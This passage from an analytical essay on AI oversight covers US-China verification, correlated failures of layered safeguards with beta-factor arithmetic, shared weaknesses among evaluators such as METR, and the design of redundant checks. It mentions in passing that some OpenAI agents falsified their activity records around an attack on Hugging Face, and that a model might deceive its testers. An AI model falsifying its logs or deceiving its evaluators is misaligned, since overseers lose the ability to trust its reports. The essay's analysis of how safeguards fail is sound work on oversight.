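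This is far from verification, since a government learns from an alert only what the other side chooses to report. It could still be useful groundwork, because inspectors would need tests that both countries accept, and a government that received a worrying signal would need somebody to call before it retaliated.

### Whether safety requires a deal with China

Amodei's plan has three steps: embedded evaluators at each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The steps don't have to happen in that order, and he expects some to be much harder than others. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he thinks the most feasible international deal would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He expects an agreement to test models before release to be harder, and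 a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to be harder still.

He compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is weak on verification, because in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile launchers from satellites, but satellite images can't show whether a data center is answering customers' questions or training a new model.

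Lifland agrees with much of what Amodei wants to do in the United States but doubts it would be enough. America's lead over China is much shorter than the many years of slowdown he has in mind, so he concludes that an international deal is probably necessary.

Amodei's figures partly support this. The extra time he hopes for is at least as long as his estimate of America's usual lead over China, so a domestic slowdown could provide that much time without giving up the lead only if it also slowed China enough.

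Another view is that no agreement with China could be trusted, and Soviet history offers some support for it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built an enormous program to make them. The treaty had no inspections, and Western governments learned the program's size only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. Even with inspections and intelligence, governments may respond slowly. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating a treaty on intermediate-range missiles but did not withdraw until 2019, a delay that an AI agreement could not survive.

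China also has reason to doubt that the United States would keep an agreement. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 even though international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Before giving up part of its AI research, the Chinese government would have to consider whether the next American president might abandon the agreement.

These cases are a strong argument against relying on promises but a weaker one against verified limits, which are meant to reduce the need for trust. Verification only has to detect a large violation before the violator gains a decisive advantage, and how hard that is depends on which side is ahead. Because the United States has a large advantage in computing power, it could probably tolerate modest Chinese cheating. China would have much more to fear from American cheating and would have reason to insist on thorough inspections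 of American data centers. American companies and officials who want a deal may find those inspections harder to accept than the limit itself.

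## How several safeguards can fail together

Company rules, outside evaluators, laws and international inspections will each miss some failures. The usual answer is redundancy, or using several safeguards so that each can stop failures the others miss. Redundancy works very well when safeguards fail for unrelated reasons, but much less well when they fail for related ones.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

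Suppose a model must pass checks by its developer, an outside evaluator and a government agency, and each misses 10% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are unrelated, the probability that all three miss a given dangerous model is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

However, mistakes are often related. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of the DC-10 airliner, which had three hydraulic lines so that it could still fly if one or two failed. All three ran through the same part of the plane, and an accident that destroyed that part cut them all.

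Reliability engineers often describe such cases with the *beta-factor model*. Let *q* be the chance that one check misses a danger, and let *β* (beta) be the share of its misses that come from a cause common to all *n* checks. The chance that every check misses is then about

P = βq + ((1 − β)q)^n.

PTC's *Beta Factor Model* assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group. If each of three checks misses 10% of dangerous models, and a tenth of those misses come from one shared cause, the three together miss 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.1%. The first term is the chance that the shared cause makes all three checks miss a model, and the second is the chance that they all miss it separately. The total is about ten times the 0.1% they would miss if their failures were fully independent, even though nine tenths of each check's misses are still unrelated to the others'.

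| Number of checks | No shared cause | *β* = 0.1 | *β* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 5.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 5.01% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 1.00% | 5.00% |

Adding checks can never bring the chance that all of them miss below *βq*. With three checks and *β* at 0.1, adding a fourth lowers that chance only from 1.07% to 1.01%, whereas halving *β* lowers it to 0.59%. Better checks also help. If each of the three missed 5% instead of 10%, with *β* still at 0.1, together they would miss 0.51%.

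The model is crude, because a real shared cause may disable two checks and leave the third working. It also needs a value for *β*, which engineers can estimate for pumps and valves from records of past failures, but nobody has such records for AI oversight. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, looks for components likely to fail together by asking whether they share a mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Similar questions about the people and institutions that oversee AI are also useful.

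### What the overseers have in common

Very few people can assess a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a handful of nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full time to do it. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Business Insider's reporting, METR has 35 staff and works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Its founder, Beth Barnes, can raise the money to expand but can't find enough qualified people, even at salaries of up to $503,000.

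METR reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in May 2026 and evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June. A danger that METR's methods miss could go unnoticed at both companies.

New laws could increase reliance on the same few auditors. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that Illinois passed a law in July requiring outside audits of whether developers keep their own safety promises. A Massachusetts bill would add independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. If every state's auditors come from the same small group, these laws will add less protection than their number suggests. Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are working on a bill that would have the government do some of the auditing until there are enough private auditors.

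Assessors and developers also share staff and friends. Barnes used to work at OpenAI. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR, and that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. People who learned their trade at the same few companies may overlook the same things, even if they are honest. People in the field rightly reply that it has always been small, and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to evaluating models.

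The evidence on common funders is more disputed. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, although Gyges points out that it accepts free use of their models. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, the main philanthropic funder of nonprofit work on AI. Coefficient Giving, whose primary donors are investors in Anthropic, funded the organization that METR grew out of and later funded a program at RAND that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the $10 million was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

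Even if nobody influences METR, an accident that destroyed much of Anthropic's value might force donors who had invested in the company to cut their support for several safety organizations just when the public most needed those organizations.

The most serious shared weakness is probably reliance on evidence from the developer. If all four layers of control in the White House Accord rely on the same incomplete logs, they can all lead to the same wrong conclusion. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their activity records in small ways around the time of the attack on Hugging Face, and larger falsifications could mislead everyone who relied on those records.

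The developer can also affect every outside test at once. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes replace a model with a weaker one when their systems are overloaded, without telling the evaluators. Companies often refuse to promise not to train on the material evaluators use, which could make later tests by anyone less reliable. Evaluators also increasingly need AI to review the records. If they use the developer's own models for this, a fault in those models could both cause a problem and hide it.

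Politics can weaken many American safeguards at once. In September 2026 the White House preferred to let the industry regulate itself, and an official told Curi that AI executives "are not 12-year-olds." The same administration directs the federal agencies that test models, buys AI for the government and has tried to limit state laws. European regulators answer to different voters, which gives some protection. But the founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of assessors, are all in the United States or Britain. Brundage and colleagues also knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before its release.

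All of this shows that the overseers are connected, but it doesn't show how often they would fail together. A *β* of 0.1 may be too high or far too low. Because *β* could be high, there is good reason not to trust the tiny number that comes from multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards.

### Whether technical methods share weaknesses

The methods that developers use to align their models may also fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven such methods with seven conditions that could make them fail. They point out that ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures coincided perfectly.

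Three of the methods require few resources and fit easily into current training: having people rate a model's answers, having another AI rate them, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that five of the seven conditions would make all three fail. For example, each could fail if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, or if a model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned.

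Developers tend to give up more when they use safety methods with fewer weaknesses. One proposal, Scientist AI, would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. It would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so a company racing its competitors would be reluctant to rely on it.

The most promising affordable combination of safeguards may be having AI systems debate each other before a human judge and altering a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's analysis, both methods clearly fail under only one of the seven conditions, in which a model generalizes wrongly from its training and behaves dangerously in new situations. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in the most capable models.

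These are two researchers' tentative judgments, not experimental results. They leave out monitoring and safety testing, which might catch failures that training misses, but a model that can deceive its trainers may also be able to deceive its testers.

For researchers developing an additional safety method, a less reliable one can reduce risk more if it fails for different reasons than the current method. Suppose a developer's current method fails 10% of the time. Adding a method that fails 5% of the time, but only when the current one fails too, would leave a 5% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 30% of the time for unrelated reasons would leave a 3% chance.

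### How extra safeguards can backfire

An extra safeguard can even make a system less safe. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons.

Adding a safeguard can itself cause a catastrophe. A plane with four engines is less likely to lose all its power than a plane with two, but it is more likely to have an engine fire that destroys it. Similarly, each new guard at a secure site might be working for terrorists. In AI, each evaluator with access to a company's secrets is another person who could leak them. This is a weak objection to the six METR employees at Anthropic, since thousands of the company's own staff already work there. The objection would be stronger if dozens of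 organizations had copies of a model's weights.

Another reason is shirking, where people check less carefully when they know others are checking. Norman mentions NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects the number of reviewers was part of the problem. An AI company's board might skim a risk report because METR has read it, while METR assumes the company has checked its own data.

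Finally, people may take more risks because they feel protected. If a new check catches half of all failures but the developer responds by taking twice as many risks, nobody is any safer. Legislators may also see less need for a law once companies have invited evaluators in.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008) built a computer simulation of Sagan's argument in *How a System Backfires*. Adding guards improved security at first, but security then declined as more infiltrators got in. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Greater risk-taking did not make security decline by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. Ghaffarzadegan based the model mostly on Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows that they are coherent but not that they are true of real guards.

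Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the results depend heavily on invented numbers. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Bunn thought it more plausible that each additional guard would reduce the others' remaining effectiveness by a percentage. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

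| Guards | Sagan: minus 15 points each time | Bunn: minus 15% each time | Bunn: minus 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, two guards are best and six are useless, but under Bunn's milder assumption, adding guards keeps helping. Bunn also argued that guards can make each other more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stay and fight, and it could assign two people to every critical task so that no single traitor could cause a disaster.

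Bunn worried that hiring guards in a hurry can mean weaker background checks, less training and tired staff. The same concern applies to AI auditing, where new laws may create demand for auditors faster than anyone can train them. His remedy was to test guard forces with mock attacks. Planted faults could test AI evaluators in the same way, individually and in groups.

Researchers who study "high-reliability organizations" are more optimistic about redundancy. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on American aircraft carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). Several people check each landing through different channels at once, and even the most junior sailor on deck must halt operations if they see a serious danger. On this view, shirking is not inevitable, because an organization can train people to check one another and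 reward them for reporting mistakes.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that these findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. The findings seem hard to apply to frontier AI, because a carrier crew practices the same landing thousands of times, while an AI developer has a new model every few months and may not yet know what a serious fault looks like. Developers could still copy the rule that anyone may stop the work. At OpenAI, staff saw warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but testing continued.

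### Plans that need everything to go right

The same arithmetic applies to whole strategies. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, a 2026 forum essay, distinguishes plans that work only if every condition holds from plans with several independent ways to succeed. Its main example is Google's safety plan of April 2025, which the essay considers the best any frontier company had published. It lists eight conditions that the plan needs:

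1. AI improves fairly predictably, without large jumps.
2. Google has time to find safeguards after a new danger appears.
3. Somebody can tell which level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests reveal dangerous capabilities when they exist.
5. The AI that helps with alignment research is itself aligned, or people can spot its misalignment, or its alignment turns out not to matter.
6. Google spends enough computing power on alignment instead of something more profitable.
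7. An AI good enough to solve alignment isn't already a mortal threat.
8. An AI short of superintelligence is able to solve alignment.

If each condition had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the plan would have a 43% chance of working. That figure may be too low, because good conditions can also occur together. For instance, Google is more likely to have time to find safeguards if AI improves slowly and predictably. A shared cause therefore makes a plan more likely to work if it needs every condition to hold, but less likely if it needs only one of several safeguards to work.

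The fifth condition is sturdier than the rest because any one of three things would satisfy it. According to the essay, more of a plan should work this way, with a second action that works if the assumption behind the first is false, and a third that works if both assumptions are false. Google's plan partly does this by including both efforts to align its models and measures to limit the damage if they turn out to be misaligned.

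Suppose governments and companies pursued three plans, each with a 43% chance of success. If the plans had nothing in common, the chance that at least one worked would be about 81%. If each plan needed eight conditions to hold, and all three shared four of them, such as gradual progress and reliable tests, the chance would be 63%. Adding more plans that needed the same four conditions could never raise it above 66%.

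Relying on a careful leading company can succeed only if the company stays ahead, remains careful under pressure, finds a method that works, and gets its rivals to adopt it or keeps them from causing a catastrophe. The plan is still worth having as one of several, but it gives little protection as a backup to regulation if the regulator's knowledge and tools all come from that company.

Several evaluators can also all depend on one person to act on their warnings. If three independent evaluators each detect 90% of dangers, together they detect 99.9%. But if a single chief executive decides what to do and acts on only half of the warnings, the evaluators and the executive together stop just under 50% of dangers, compared with 45% if there were only one evaluator. A second person with the power to act can raise that share above 50%, which adding evaluators can't do.

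### Combining safeguards well

These arguments favor a few safeguards that differ greatly over many that are alike.

Evaluators should have different funders. Brundage and colleagues list several possible funding sources besides philanthropy and the developers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy and the businesses that use AI. Each has its own bias, so a mixture would be safer than the best single source. For example, an insurer might neglect disasters too large for it to pay for, while a philanthropic funder might focus almost entirely on them.

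Evaluators should also rely on different evidence. One team could test the model directly, another could interview employees, and another could use records that the developer can't alter, such as measurements of a data center's power use. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems before OpenAI understood what had happened, partly because Hugging Face had its own records. To discourage shirking, each team should write down its conclusions before reading anyone else's, and a named person should be responsible for each part of the work.

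Warnings should go to bodies with different legal powers. A board can halt a release, a regulator can impose a fine, a court can award damages, and a foreign government can keep a model out of its market. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling the board first and the government later. This gives the company a fair chance to respond, but it could also let the board delay a warning. When a danger is urgent, evaluators should be able to tell both on the same day.

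Safeguards will sometimes give conflicting results, so someone has to decide in advance how to handle them. Suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones.

| What it takes to stop a model | Dangerous models that get through | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One objection | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two objections | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Three objections | 27.1% | 0.01% |

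Letting any one evaluator veto a model is by far the safest rule, but it stops about one safe model in seven. A reasonable compromise is for one objection to cause a short pause while the other evaluators examine the evidence behind it. Two of the three could then let an ordinary release go ahead. For a step that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights, the pause should last until all three agree. An evaluator who could not get the necessary evidence should count as objecting, since otherwise a developer could win approval by withholding it.
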